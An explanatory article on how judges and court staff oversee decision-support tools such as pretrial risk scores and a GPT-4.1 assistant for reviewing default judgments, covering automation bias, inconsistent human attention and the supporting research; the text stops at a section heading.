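# Human oversight of AI decision support in courts, and why human attention to it is inconsistent

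## What does it mean for a judge to oversee a decision-support system?

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, recommendation, summary or draft and leaves the decision to that person. Courts use these systems to help decide who waits for trial at home, how long a sentence should be and whether a prisoner gets parole. They also increasingly use them to handle documents. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, meaning a judge or court officer who reviews each output and can accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. A decision that departs from the system's recommendation is called an override. The European Union's AI Act legally requires this kind of oversight for high-risk systems.

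The tools fall into three kinds. A risk assessment instrument uses recorded facts to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss court or reoffend. A filing-review system checks incoming documents for defects, such as a missing signature, and sorts them into queues. A generative assistant, built on the same kind of language model as a chatbot, summarises a brief or drafts an order for the judge to sign. The overseer has to look for wrong estimates from the risk instrument, defects that the filing system missed, and false statements in the assistant's fluent text.

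Risk instruments have by far the largest body of research behind them. In *Man and Machine*, a review of work from computer science, economics, law and psychology, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) explain that a missed hearing or a new arrest provides a fairly clear test of a prediction, while the correctness of a legal opinion is very hard to measure. They also point out that the term "AI" overstates the sophistication of most risk instruments in use, which rely on old statistical methods. The only working example of advanced machine learning they found was a system at Pennsylvania's parole board. The rest are close to checklists, in which someone answers a fixed set of questions and the points for each answer are added up to give a score.

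### One bail case, from record to order

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a checklist of this kind. A Texas foundation, now part of Arnold Ventures, developed it in 2013 and gives it to courts for free. According to Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the researchers began with 960 possible risk factors and 746,525 cases in which the defendant was released before trial, and kept the nine that predicted best.

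In this invented example, police have arrested a 21-year-old man for carrying a gun illegally. He has one felony conviction, for burglary, and a judge sentenced him to 90 days in jail for it. Last year he missed a hearing and the court issued a warrant. The table applies the points in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the national initiative that helps courts use the tool. A dash means that the factor does not count toward that score.

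| Factor | Answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence violent | No | – | – | 0 |
| Charge already pending | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior conviction of either sort | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior violent conviction | None | – | 0 | 0 |
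| Missed hearing, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
| Missed hearing, older | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence of 14 days or more | Yes | – | 2 | – |
| **Total points** | | 3 | 6 | 1 |
| **Result** | | 4 out of 6 | 4 out of 6 | No flag |

The assessor, the member of staff who reads the records and enters the answers, is the first person who could notice an error. The assessor also makes most of the human judgments in the scoring. The initiative's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) has pages of rules for awkward records. Jail databases sometimes contain the wrong birth date. If an out-of-state record does not show whether a charge is still pending, the assessor leaves the charge out. A past jail sentence counts if a judge imposed at least 14 days on a single charge, even if the person served it at weekends. A suspended prison term does not count, and neither do several shorter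 sentences that add up to more than 14 days. If the assessor misreads our defendant's 90 days and enters "no", the defendant's new-arrest total drops from 6 to 4, and his score drops from 4 to 3.

Software then calculates the scores. The initiative's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid assessors to do this by hand, so arithmetic errors should be rare. Assessors can still misread records, and the guide to *High-Fidelity Implementation of the Public Safety Assessment* acknowledges that automation does not ensure a correct reading of someone's criminal history. In some places the software also takes answers directly from court databases, and a faulty link can then put a wrong answer on the form without anyone having read the record.

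The report must show all nine answers along with the scores, which makes the answers practical to check. Anyone with the defendant's rap sheet, the printed list of past arrests and sentences, can see that "prior sentence: no" is wrong if the sheet lists "90 days, county jail". The prosecutor has a motive to catch errors that make the score too low, and the defence lawyer has a motive to catch errors that make it too high.

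A grid that each locality draws up then pairs the two scores with a suggested level of supervision. At this step, the judge needs to notice when the grid doesn't fit the case. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives the example of a person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge. The PSA score is very low, and the grid alone might suggest hardly any conditions. Some older grids adjusted for danger automatically. In New Orleans, according to the city, a violence flag raised the defendant's risk level by one. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research now advises against automatic increases for serious charges and leaves such adjustments to the judge, case by case.

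At the hearing, the defendant's lawyer explains that the defendant missed last year's court date because he was in hospital. Under the manual, the assessor still counts the missed hearing but may tell the judge about the hospital stay. Without the missed hearing, the failure-to-appear total would be 1 instead of 3 and the resulting score 2 instead of 4, while the new-arrest score would not change. The judge cannot alter the score but decides the conditions, and can order lighter ones than the grid suggests.

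Much of this checking failed in San Francisco in July 2017. According to KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017), a judge followed the PSA recommendation and released a 19-year-old whom police had arrested for gun possession while he was on felony probation. Five days later a photographer died in a robbery. Prosecutors charged the 19-year-old, who pleaded not guilty. The nonprofit that ran the tool said its staff had apparently miscounted his earlier days in jail. ABC7 News traced the mistake to the ninth question, on prior sentences, where the answer given was "no" although he had served three months. On the published table, a "yes" there adds two points, which always raises the new-arrest score by one step unless it is already 6. The victim's sister complained that nobody, including the district attorney, had opposed the release. The judge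 had access to the rap sheet, at least in theory.

Reviewing assessments afterwards can catch errors that a hearing misses, if reviewers check enough of them. The San Francisco Superior Court complained in its *Response to San Francisco Pretrials' (SF Pretrial) Outcome Data* (2026) that the sheriff's office had reviewed only 22 assessments, while staff completed 8,134 in 2025. The sheriff's office put their accuracy at 98 per cent. That can't be the share of the 22 assessments that were free of errors, because a single faulty one would lower the figure to 95 per cent. If it is the share of the 198 individual answers that were correct, about four answers were wrong, and as many as four of the 22 assessments could contain an error. The court was ending its relationship with the nonprofit SF Pretrial by then and had reason to be critical, but it was right that the sample was too small.

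COMPAS, a commercial instrument that courts use at several stages of a criminal case, produces a different kind of number, a rank. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) explains that the software compares a person's raw score with those of a group of offenders and reports the tenth in which it falls. Someone with a 4 scores as riskier than 30 per cent of the group and less risky than 60 per cent. Scores of 1 to 4 usually count as low, 5 to 7 as moderate and 8 to 10 as high. An 8 does not mean an 80 per cent chance of anything, and because each agency picks its own comparison group, the same answers could produce a different score elsewhere. The company discloses little about the weights, though researchers who tried to reconstruct them found something close to a plain weighted sum. A judge can trace a PSA score back to its nine answers much more easily than a COMPAS score back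 to its inputs.

Judges also have to interpret PSA scores. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) examined 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico and found that 90 per cent of defendants with the lowest failure-to-appear score came to court, as did 48.5 per cent of those with the highest score, 6. A judge who takes a 6 to mean that a defendant will abscond has therefore misread the score, even if every answer on the form is correct.

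### What the judge adds

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi use a few symbols to explain the reasoning for having a judge oversee the tool. Let X stand for the recorded facts, such as age, charges and criminal history. The tool's prediction is f(X), where f is the scoring rule. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε), where g is however the judge turns these inputs into a prediction. U stands for relevant facts outside the recorded data, such as remorse, a gang tattoo or the hospital stay in our example. ε is noise, which is anything irrelevant to the case that makes decisions vary when they should be alike, such as the defendant's manner or the judge's tiredness.

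The case for oversight is that a judge has access to U, which the tool lacks, while the tool applies the same rule to every defendant, which a judge does not. Together they could cover each other's weaknesses, provided that the judge brings in U without too much ε. This is hard because the judge is often exposed to both at once. For example, the hearing that reveals the hospital stay, which is part of U, also shows the judge the defendant's sullen face, which can add to ε.

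The notation treats the inputs, X, as given, but in the San Francisco case one of the inputs was false, and the scoring rule worked as designed on it. Oversight therefore includes comparing the typed answers with the file, which is duller work than weighing remorse.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that public argument tends to treat as one. They ask how well the tool predicts, whether it predicts better than judges do, and how its advice affects judges' decisions. Answering one does not settle the others. On the first question, they cite a review of six pretrial instruments that scored from 0.64 to 0.73 on a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. These instruments have real predictive power, but judges might predict as well. Even a tool that predicts better than judges may change nothing in court if they ignore it. And a judge who departs from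 the advice has not necessarily predicted badly, since a sentence may also serve deterrence or retribution, which risk scores do not measure.

### Relying too much, too little and well

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it usually works. A magistrate who has read four hundred accurate PSA reports and no longer opens the rap sheets behind them is complacent, even if the next report is right. Tiredness can look the same to an observer. People detect fewer rare signals the longer they spend monitoring, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A clerk who misses more defective filings in the fourth hour of screening than in the first may not trust the software any more than before.

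Automation bias means giving an automated recommendation more weight than the available evidence warrants, as when a judge decides a case on the label "low risk" even though two police reports describe recent threats. It causes two kinds of error. An error of omission is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, filing software accepts a petition that arrived after the deadline, and the clerk accepts it too, although the date stamp is in plain view. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation despite available contrary evidence, such as releasing a defendant because a report lists no prior sentence when the rap sheet on the bench shows one.

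The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is discounting algorithmic advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgment. For example, a judge might disregard all low scores after seeing one low-scoring defendant commit a serious crime, even though the scores still predict better than the judge does. Selective adherence is following a system's advice for some kinds of cases or groups of people and ignoring it for others. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report an example from Virginia, where judges' departures from a sentencing tool's advice varied with defendants' age, marital status, employment and race, and were associated with longer sentences for Black defendants.

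Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In the hypothetical bail case, the judge would accept the new-arrest score, which rests on accurate facts, and discount the failure-to-appear score because of the hospital stay. No fixed rate of agreement with the tool amounts to appropriate reliance. A judge who overrides every tenth recommendation at random is exercising discretion but not overseeing the tool, because the overrides don't depend on whether the advice is right.

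*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system without consulting accessible evidence against it. This is close to complacency, and the paper treats it as a kind of negligence. In the strong form, the person considers that evidence but defers to the system anyway, treating its judgment as having more authority than their own. Published accounts of the San Francisco release do not establish which form occurred, if either did. A judge who never opened the rap sheet would have shown weak bias, while one who read it, saw the jail term and deferred to the score would have shown strong bias. But the judge might also have read it and concluded, independently of the score, that supervision would be enough.

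One might doubt that strong bias really occurs, because a person who sees contrary evidence, feels unsure and defers to a tool with a good record may be acting sensibly. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is well placed only when it matches what the system can do, however confident the user is. Their example is a loan officer who knows that a scoring system's data under-represent people with irregular incomes but still defers to it about such an applicant. A similar case could easily arise in court. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) records that the makers of the COMPAS pretrial scale built it on 2,831 felony defendants from a study in Kent County, Michigan. A judge in another state who knows this, has good contrary evidence about someone facing a misdemeanour charge and still defers to the score has little excuse. The reply is weaker where it relies on the decision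 turning out wrong, since a sound policy of deferring will also produce some bad outcomes.

In one experiment, players had to decide whether to cooperate with a stranger after studying that person's past choices. Among players who had judged the stranger very unlikely to cooperate, 6 per cent cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44 per cent when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect. The participants were players in a game, not judges, but the result shows people setting aside a conclusion they had already reached.

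Deference that looks like bias can come from overload or incentives instead. On this account, contrary evidence counts as accessible only if someone in that role could recognise it with reasonable effort, so a magistrate with two minutes per case and a forty-page file may be overloaded rather than biased. Incentives can also lead judges to defer. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that tools like COMPAS predict behaviour reliably but preferred to use them because doing so lowered the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A Los Angeles prosecutor told KPBS that judges who fear being overturned will follow an algorithm that favours release, even against their own instinct and the record. Such judges may defer even when they have read the whole file and don't overtrust the score.

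## Why are decision-support tools proposed as a remedy for inattentive judging?

Overtrusting a score does harm only if the judge would have decided better without it, which advocates of decision-support tools doubt. They point out that people tire, react to irrelevant details and often lack time to read the file. Hospitals adopt software that reads scans for much the same reason. Advocates hope that a consistent tool will reduce the noise in judges' decisions (ε in the previous section).

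*Can AI Help Courts be Fair and Just?*, a set of slides by Chen, an economist who studies courts, lists irrelevant influences on judges' decisions that researchers have reported, including the weather, a football result, the defendant's birthday and a first initial shared with the judge. Chen and co-workers could also predict asylum decisions with 80 per cent accuracy on the day a case opened, which Chen treats as a sign of snap judgment. That sign is ambiguous, because the court knows an applicant's nationality from the start, and conditions in the home country are legitimately relevant to the claim.

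Judges also seem to use less of the file than they think they do. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 1975 study of judges who said they weighed charges, criminal history, employment and local ties when setting bail, but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In a later experiment, a two-factor rule best described the decisions of 75.5 per cent of participants, and records from two British courts showed a similar pattern. These findings cast doubt on the idea that judges weigh everything in the file, but they don't prove that the decisions were bad, because simple rules can be surprisingly accurate.

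### The hungry judge

The most famous evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. In *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011) analysed 1,112 rulings, mostly on parole requests, that eight experienced judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. They granted about 65 per cent of requests at the start of a session and nearly zero by the end. After a break, the rate returned to about 65 per cent.

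Danziger and colleagues suggested that repeated decisions wear judges down and make them fall back on the status quo, which for a prisoner means staying in prison. Refusing was indeed less work. Unfavourable rulings took 5.2 minutes on average and had written verdicts of about 47 words, compared with 7.4 minutes and about 90 words for favourable rulings.

This explanation works only if the order of cases is arbitrary. If weaker requests tended to come later, approvals would fall even if the judge never tired. Danziger and colleagues argued that the order depended on when prisoners' lawyers arrived, that the lawyers could not see how many cases had gone before, and that judges chose their breaks without knowing what the next case was. The seriousness of the crime, the time served and the number of previous prison terms showed no pattern that could account for the decline.

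Jeffrey Rachlinski, who studies judges at Cornell Law School, was unconvinced. He said in Scientific American's *Hungry Judges Dispense Rough Justice* (2011) that the judges might have ordered their cases without the researchers realising. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard then interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and usually left prisoners without lawyers until last. Those prisoners succeed less often, so that practice alone would produce a decline. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they controlled for legal representation. *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited* (Glöckner, 2016) points out that they did not report whether it was still as large.

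Glöckner's own objection rests on a simulation of a judge who makes no errors, never tires and receives cases in random order, but wants to stop for lunch at roughly a set time. She estimates how long the next case will take from clues such as the amount of paper in the file, and does not start a case that would overrun. Because favourable rulings take longer, the cases she still has time for just before lunch are mostly refusals. With five minutes left, only 12 per cent of the favourable cases would fit, compared with 46 per cent of the unfavourable ones. Since 36 per cent of all requests succeed, about 13 per cent of the cases that fit would be favourable. The long case she put off opens the next session, which helps explain the jump in favourable rulings after the break.

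This simulation is weak because it gives the judge a clue about the next case, whereas Danziger and colleagues say that judges learned nothing about a case until the prisoner appeared. Glöckner therefore also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops once a case has run past the time limit. The decline disappeared. It returned when he added a slight correlation between successive rulings and left out the last 5 per cent of cases in each session, as the original researchers had done for their graph, but the drop was only about 15 per cent. Without foresight, the artefact explains only a small part of the fall from 65 per cent to nearly zero.

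The fall is suspiciously large. Glöckner calculates that it is more than twice the conventional threshold for a large effect in psychology. An attempt to replicate mental depletion in 23 laboratories found an effect close to zero. In the Nautilus article *Impossibly Hungry Judges*, the psychologist Daniel Lakens argues for dismissing the finding outright because no psychological mechanism could be that strong. That is a good reason to stop quoting the original figures, but a smaller effect may still exist.

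New data suggest that parole approvals do fall during a session. Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025), in *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, examined 804 further parole rulings from the same setting, made in 2005, 2006 and 2008. Approvals fell from about 60 per cent to about 30 per cent as a session went on. This drop is smaller than the one first reported, and they give as one reason that they kept the last cases of each session in the data, which fits Glöckner's criticism. The presence or experience of lawyers did not account for the decline, and they found little sign that judges were aiming for a particular session length.

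Two of the four researchers also worked on the 2011 study, so this is not an independent replication. Their account of the order of cases has changed somewhat. The 2011 paper attributed it almost entirely to when the lawyers arrived. They now report that officials told them the prison service set the order at random, though late vans and lawyers sometimes disrupted it.

If the order of cases was arbitrary, the late refusals did harm. Meier and colleagues compared prisoners whose chances of parole differed because of their place in the queue, and estimated that each extra percentage point lowered the chance of returning to prison by 0.6 percentage points. A tired judge who refuses parole out of caution may therefore make the public less safe.

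Fatigue is only one possible cause, and it does not fit other courts. In *Motivational Drivers for Serial Position Effects*, Plonsky, Chen and colleagues (2023) analysed 386,109 decisions by American immigration judges and found that the judges became more lenient as they worked through their cases. This continued across breaks, although rest should have interrupted it if fatigue were the cause. Plonsky and colleagues attribute the effect to a wish to be, or to appear, consistent. For the parole boards, the evidence supports a moderate effect of case order, whose cause remains uncertain, but not a general rule that hungry judges are harsh.

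### Expecting the run to end

There is firmer evidence for a different inconsistency in American asylum courts. After four heads in a row, many people feel that tails is due, although the odds are still even, a mistake known as the gambler's fallacy. A judge who has just granted asylum twice might similarly expect the third claim to be weak, and that expectation might affect how the judge reads it.

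*Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy* (Chen, Moskowitz and Shue, 2016) tests whether a judge's previous decision affects the next one. American immigration courts assign cases to judges at random, and each judge takes them in the order they were filed. One applicant's result should therefore not help to predict the next, after adjusting for how generous each judge is and for changes in the cases reaching each court. The paper found that judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to reject an applicant after approving the previous one. The effect was stronger after a run of similar decisions, among less experienced judges and among those who granted about half of all claims.

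The words "up to" matter here, because the largest figure comes from a narrow group of cases. In slides on the same research, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) put the effect at about half a percentage point across all 150,357 decisions. An early version of the paper, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014), gives a formula for converting such an effect into the share of decisions that it reverses:

share reversed = 2βa(1 − a)

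Here β is the size of the effect and a is the share of claims that judges grant overall. The product a(1 − a) is never more than 0.25, so an effect of 3.3 points reverses at most 1.65 per cent of decisions, which the researchers round to two per cent. An effect of half a point reverses at most one decision in 400. In their data, that would still be about 375 people who were sent away or allowed to stay partly because of who came before them.

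Because nobody can say which of the asylum decisions were wrong, the researchers looked for the same pattern where errors are visible, among baseball umpires, whose calls they could compare with the measured path of the ball, and among Indian loan officers reviewing old applications in random order. According to Chicago Booth's *What's Next, Heads or Tails?*, loan officers who earned money for every approval, good or bad, were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the one before. The effect shrank when officers had stronger incentives to be accurate, and when they spent longer on the application. The article mentions that some might take the pattern as an argument for automation, but giving judges more time per case might also help, and would not require software.

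Chen and colleagues could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which an average claim looks weak because it follows a strong one. This leaves some doubt about why judges alternate, but the finding that they alternate slightly more than they should has held up. Random assignment makes that finding more trustworthy than the parole result.

### What a bail algorithm found out about judges

Order effects are a weak reason to buy software, since a court could instead mandate breaks or shuffle its cases. A bigger argument for the tools is that judges may be poor at predicting who will miss court, whatever the time of day. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017; journal version 2018) is the leading attempt to measure this, using bail decisions from New York City.

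They first trained a program on past cases to estimate each defendant's risk. The program builds a series of decision trees, each a short chain of yes-or-no questions about recorded facts, and each new tree mainly corrects the errors of the earlier ones. This method is much more flexible than a checklist such as the PSA.

Comparing the program's estimates with judges' decisions is hard because a judge who detains a low-risk defendant may be punishing him rather than predicting badly. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly to avoid this problem, since bail law tells judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will misbehave before trial, chiefly by missing court.

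The other difficulty is that nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. Released defendants with the same age, charge and record may be a poor guide, because the judge may have detained him because of U, the facts outside the recorded data. For example, he may have told the judge that he was planning to leave the state. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the outcomes, or labels, exist only for the people whom judges selected for release.

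Kleinberg and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. Because cases were assigned roughly at random, both groups saw similar defendants. For example, a lenient judge and a strict judge might each see 100 people. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 14 miss court, and the strict judge releases 80, of whom 12 miss court. The program then picks the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to keep in jail. If six of those ten had missed court, eight no-shows remain among the other 80. The program would match the strict judge's release rate with eight no-shows instead of 12, and the calculation uses only observed outcomes.

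Dyevre and Shahvaroughi recount that stricter judges drew the additional people they detained from across the whole range of predicted risk. If judges agreed on who was dangerous and differed only in how much danger they would tolerate, the stricter ones would have detained the next-riskiest people. Judges also released people with a 75 per cent predicted risk at nearly the same rate as people with a 48 per cent risk.

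Kleinberg and colleagues used these data to simulate two policies. If the courts detained as many people as before but let the program choose them, crime, which here mainly means failing to appear in court, would fall by up to 24.7 per cent. If they instead kept crime at its existing level, they could detain up to 41.9 per cent fewer people. A court could pursue either gain or a mixture of the two, but it could not have both in full. The program could achieve such gains while reducing racial disparities.

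Both policies would release some people whom the judges had detained, so the estimates depend partly on outcomes that nobody observed. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, there was no released group to compare, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about what the judges might have known. The simulations also estimate how much better the choices could be if courts followed the program's ranking every time, rather than the effect of showing the ranking to a judge.

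The study found that judges paid too much attention to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it did better than they did. The model learned how judges usually respond to the recorded facts and left out the noise, such as whatever made one judge harsher on a particular morning. If judges had mostly been using valuable private information, leaving it out should have made the decisions worse. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that judges treat noise as signal.

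A later study by Ashesh Rambachan used the same data with weaker assumptions about what judges want. A judge who would rather detain ten harmless people than release one who absconds is severe, but may still assess each person's risk correctly. Rambachan allowed for such differences and, as Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report, still estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The estimate does not show what share of decisions are mistaken or how many of the other judges predict well.

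Rambachan also found a clear gain from letting an algorithm decide the kinds of cases in which judges make systematic mistakes. When the algorithm replaced every human decision, the benefit depended on how one weighed detention against misconduct. These results favour helping judges with particular weaknesses over handing all decisions to software.

### Four minutes per case in Los Angeles

Bail judges have a defendant in front of them and usually a lawyer on each side, but in a default judgment, the court rules for the plaintiff because the defendant never responded. Only 6 per cent of defendants respond in debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. If the company suing has the wrong balance or waited too long to sue, a court employee is often the only person who could notice.

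For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues worked with the court to find out how often this check fails. The court sends its staff up to 30,000 requests a year. From the number of requests and the hours available, the researchers estimate that research attorneys spend four minutes on each, in which they must verify more than a dozen legal requirements. A case file averages about 55 pages, so a reviewer who looked at every page would have less than five seconds for each.

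The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and sue to collect them. Three trained law students independently checked each case against written guidelines, and disagreements were settled by majority. They found that 4 per cent of the cases had a major defect that should have prevented judgment, such as a lawsuit filed after the legal deadline. In 10 per cent, the company had asked for more than its original complaint justified, and the court should have reduced the award. In 32 per cent, the company should have corrected errors before getting judgment, and it could probably have fixed many of them. If the 4 per cent figure held across 30,000 requests a year, about 1,200 people would lose cases each year that the court should have thrown out.

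The audit's findings are somewhat uncertain because the checkers sometimes disagreed on five of the seven requirements, where their agreement ranged from moderate to substantial by the usual statistical standard. Still, of 92 cases sampled as requests for default judgment, the court rejected none for failing these requirements, although six had defects that should have led to rejection. The court had four minutes per case, so overload may explain this better than inattention.

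#### How the assistant finds its evidence

The team built a generative tool called the Default Assistant to do the searching. It converts the scanned file into text and stores each page separately. For each legal question, such as when the debtor last made a payment, it retrieves the four or ten pages that seem most relevant. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then picks out the quotations and tables that bear on the question.

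Before the model answers, ordinary software searches the original file for each extract, replaces the model's version with an exact copy, and discards any extract it cannot find. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and explains why, with links to the evidence. In one case, the assistant reported a last payment on 4 December 2022 and quoted the sentence giving that date on page 2 of the complaint. The reviewer could open the page, see the sentence highlighted, and decide whether the four-year deadline had passed.

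This design prevents the assistant from supporting its answer with an invented quotation. The assistant can still retrieve the wrong page or misread a sentence, and an accurate quotation might make a wrong conclusion look more trustworthy. The reviewer still has to check the answer, but confirming a date on a highlighted page takes much less time than finding it in 55 pages.

#### The trial with law students

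Worledge and colleagues then tested the assistant with 66 law students, whom they trained for 80 minutes and randomly split into two groups. Each student was assigned 12 cases, with up to ten minutes to review each. Both groups used the same online checklist, but only one saw the assistant's recommendations and citations. Each group produced 204 case reviews.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement, a relative gain of 6.0 per cent. They also took 25.9 per cent less time, saving about 13 seconds per requirement. Their confidence rose slightly, but the change was small enough to be due to chance.

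The results for individual requirements are more informative. In the table, recall is the share of real defects that the students caught. The charge-off balance is the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, and the chain of title is the record of who has owned the debt since.

| Requirement | Defects | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with assistant | Recall alone | Recall with assistant |
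|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment and deadline | 32 | 78% | 88% | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 92% | 68% | 63% |
| Request matches complaint | 18 | 90% | 91% | 61% | 94% |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 86% | 95% | 79% | 86% |
| Chain of title | 6 | 88% | 93% | 50% | 50% |
| Agreement to the debt | 0 | 95% | 98% | – | – |
| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 99% | – | – |

The accuracy gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a fact. On the charge-off balance, students with the assistant made 62 per cent fewer errors. But most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. On the payment date, the published rates imply that students working alone rejected about 42 valid filings, and students with the assistant about 23. Students with the assistant caught only slightly more real defects, 31 compared with 29.

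Across all requirements, the same rates imply that students caught 67 of 89 defects alone and 75 with the assistant. Six of the eight extra catches came from one requirement, that the request match the complaint. Worledge and colleagues warn that the change there reflects only one or two cases, presumably because several students reviewed the same file. Students missed half the defects in the chain of title with or without the assistant, even though a failure on that requirement should defeat the whole case.

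The court hardly ever rejected a request, while students working alone rejected too many. The tool led students to accept more valid requests, but there is no evidence yet that it would lead the court to reject more defective ones. The effect on court staff could be larger than in the trial, since they have more defects left to catch, but nobody has measured it.

The researchers also checked for over-reliance by counting how often students accepted an error from the assistant that students without it had avoided. This happened in a few cases on most requirements, although students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They gained more by accepting its correct advice than they lost by accepting its errors. On six of the seven requirements, students using the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone, though these differences could be due to chance. The exception was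 the comparison of request with complaint, where the assistant scored 93 per cent and the students using it scored 91.

In a separate test, replacing defendants' names with ones that suggested a different race or gender barely changed the assistant's accuracy. That is reassuring about names, but addresses or purchasing patterns might also hint at someone's background.

Some conditions of the trial probably made the students better reviewers than court staff can be. The students had ten minutes instead of four and an explicit checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks and which may improve accuracy even without AI. But they were new to the work, while court staff often have months of experience and feedback from judges. The trial also lasted only four hours, including training. Someone using the assistant daily for a year might learn where it tends to go wrong, or might stop checking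 its output.

### From inconsistent judges to inconsistent users

Proponents often argue that decision-support tools will help because people are inconsistent. That inference is weak, because the same inconsistent person decides when to use the tool. If a judge's attention drifts in the afternoon, her attention to the risk report may drift too.

A tool can make a judge's estimates more or less consistent, depending on how steadily she uses it. Suppose she would put a defendant's risk at 30 per cent on a good morning and 50 per cent on a bad one, and the tool's estimate is always 20 per cent. If she gives the tool half the weight every time, her estimates become 25 and 35 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 10. If she follows the tool completely on good mornings and ignores it on bad ones, her estimates become 20 and 50 per cent, and the gap grows to 30 points.

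The tool in this example was perfectly consistent, but the judge's use of it added noise. If the weight she gave it depended on the defendant rather than the morning, the result would be selective adherence, not just noise. In Kentucky, for instance, judges set aside lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones.

Even if judges are inconsistent, a decision-support tool helps only if it changes their decisions in the cases they get wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges overreact to the current charge. A risk score could correct this, but only if judges accept it when the charge is serious and the score is low, which is when accepting it feels most dangerous. Judges who follow the score only when it confirms their first impression will often agree with it but decide almost exactly as they did before.

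The Los Angeles trial is better evidence for the tools than the parole study because it measured people using one. The students could check most of the assistant's answers against the file faster than they could have found them, which suggests that tools are likely to help inconsistent people when their answers are quick to check. A bail judge can check the nine answers behind a PSA score, but the file cannot show whether the defendant will miss court. Software can also help without giving advice. Chen, for example, uses machine learning to look for signs of inattention in judges' past decisions.

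Even when checking is easy, a person still has to do it. An attorney with four minutes could use the assistant's citations to examine all seven requirements properly, or could see that each is marked "satisfied" and move on. Both approaches would save time and would usually give the same result. Worledge and colleagues are planning a year-long study with the court, which should give its staff time to form good or bad habits.

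## Why do people stop checking a machine that is usually right?

Since the Second World War, psychologists have studied how people's attention to machines fades, mostly by testing them on radar displays and simulated cockpits. The ideas of complacency and automation bias come from this work, which also suggests several reasons why people check less.

### The clock test

During the Second World War, British aircrews used radar to search the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. The operators were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, yet they missed more of the submarines' blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his Clock Test, observers watched a pointer move round a dial in steps and had to report its occasional double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Academies chapter on attention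 in tank crews, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session.

People get worse at detecting signals the longer they keep watch. Many experiments have reproduced this decline, called the vigilance decrement, which is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes. People also detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, but those who first train with frequent signals do better even after signals become rare.

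*The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Signal detection theory distinguishes two reasons a person might miss more signals. Their sensitivity, which is how well they can tell signals from everything else, may have fallen, or their response criterion, which is how much evidence they want before reporting a signal, may have become stricter. Suppose a clerk queries every smudged date at nine o'clock but only the plainly late ones at noon. She catches fewer defects at noon, but she also queries fewer valid filings, because her criterion has become stricter. If her sensitivity had fallen instead, she would miss more defects without querying fewer valid filings.

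Many studies reviewed in the National Academies chapter found that observers adopted a stricter criterion, meaning they needed stronger evidence before reporting a signal, perhaps because they learned how rare signals are. According to the 2025 review, it is still an open question whether people miss signals for this reason or because they become less able to detect them. The review adds a third possibility, that people stop looking for a while, which is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the other two.

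### Bainbridge's ironies

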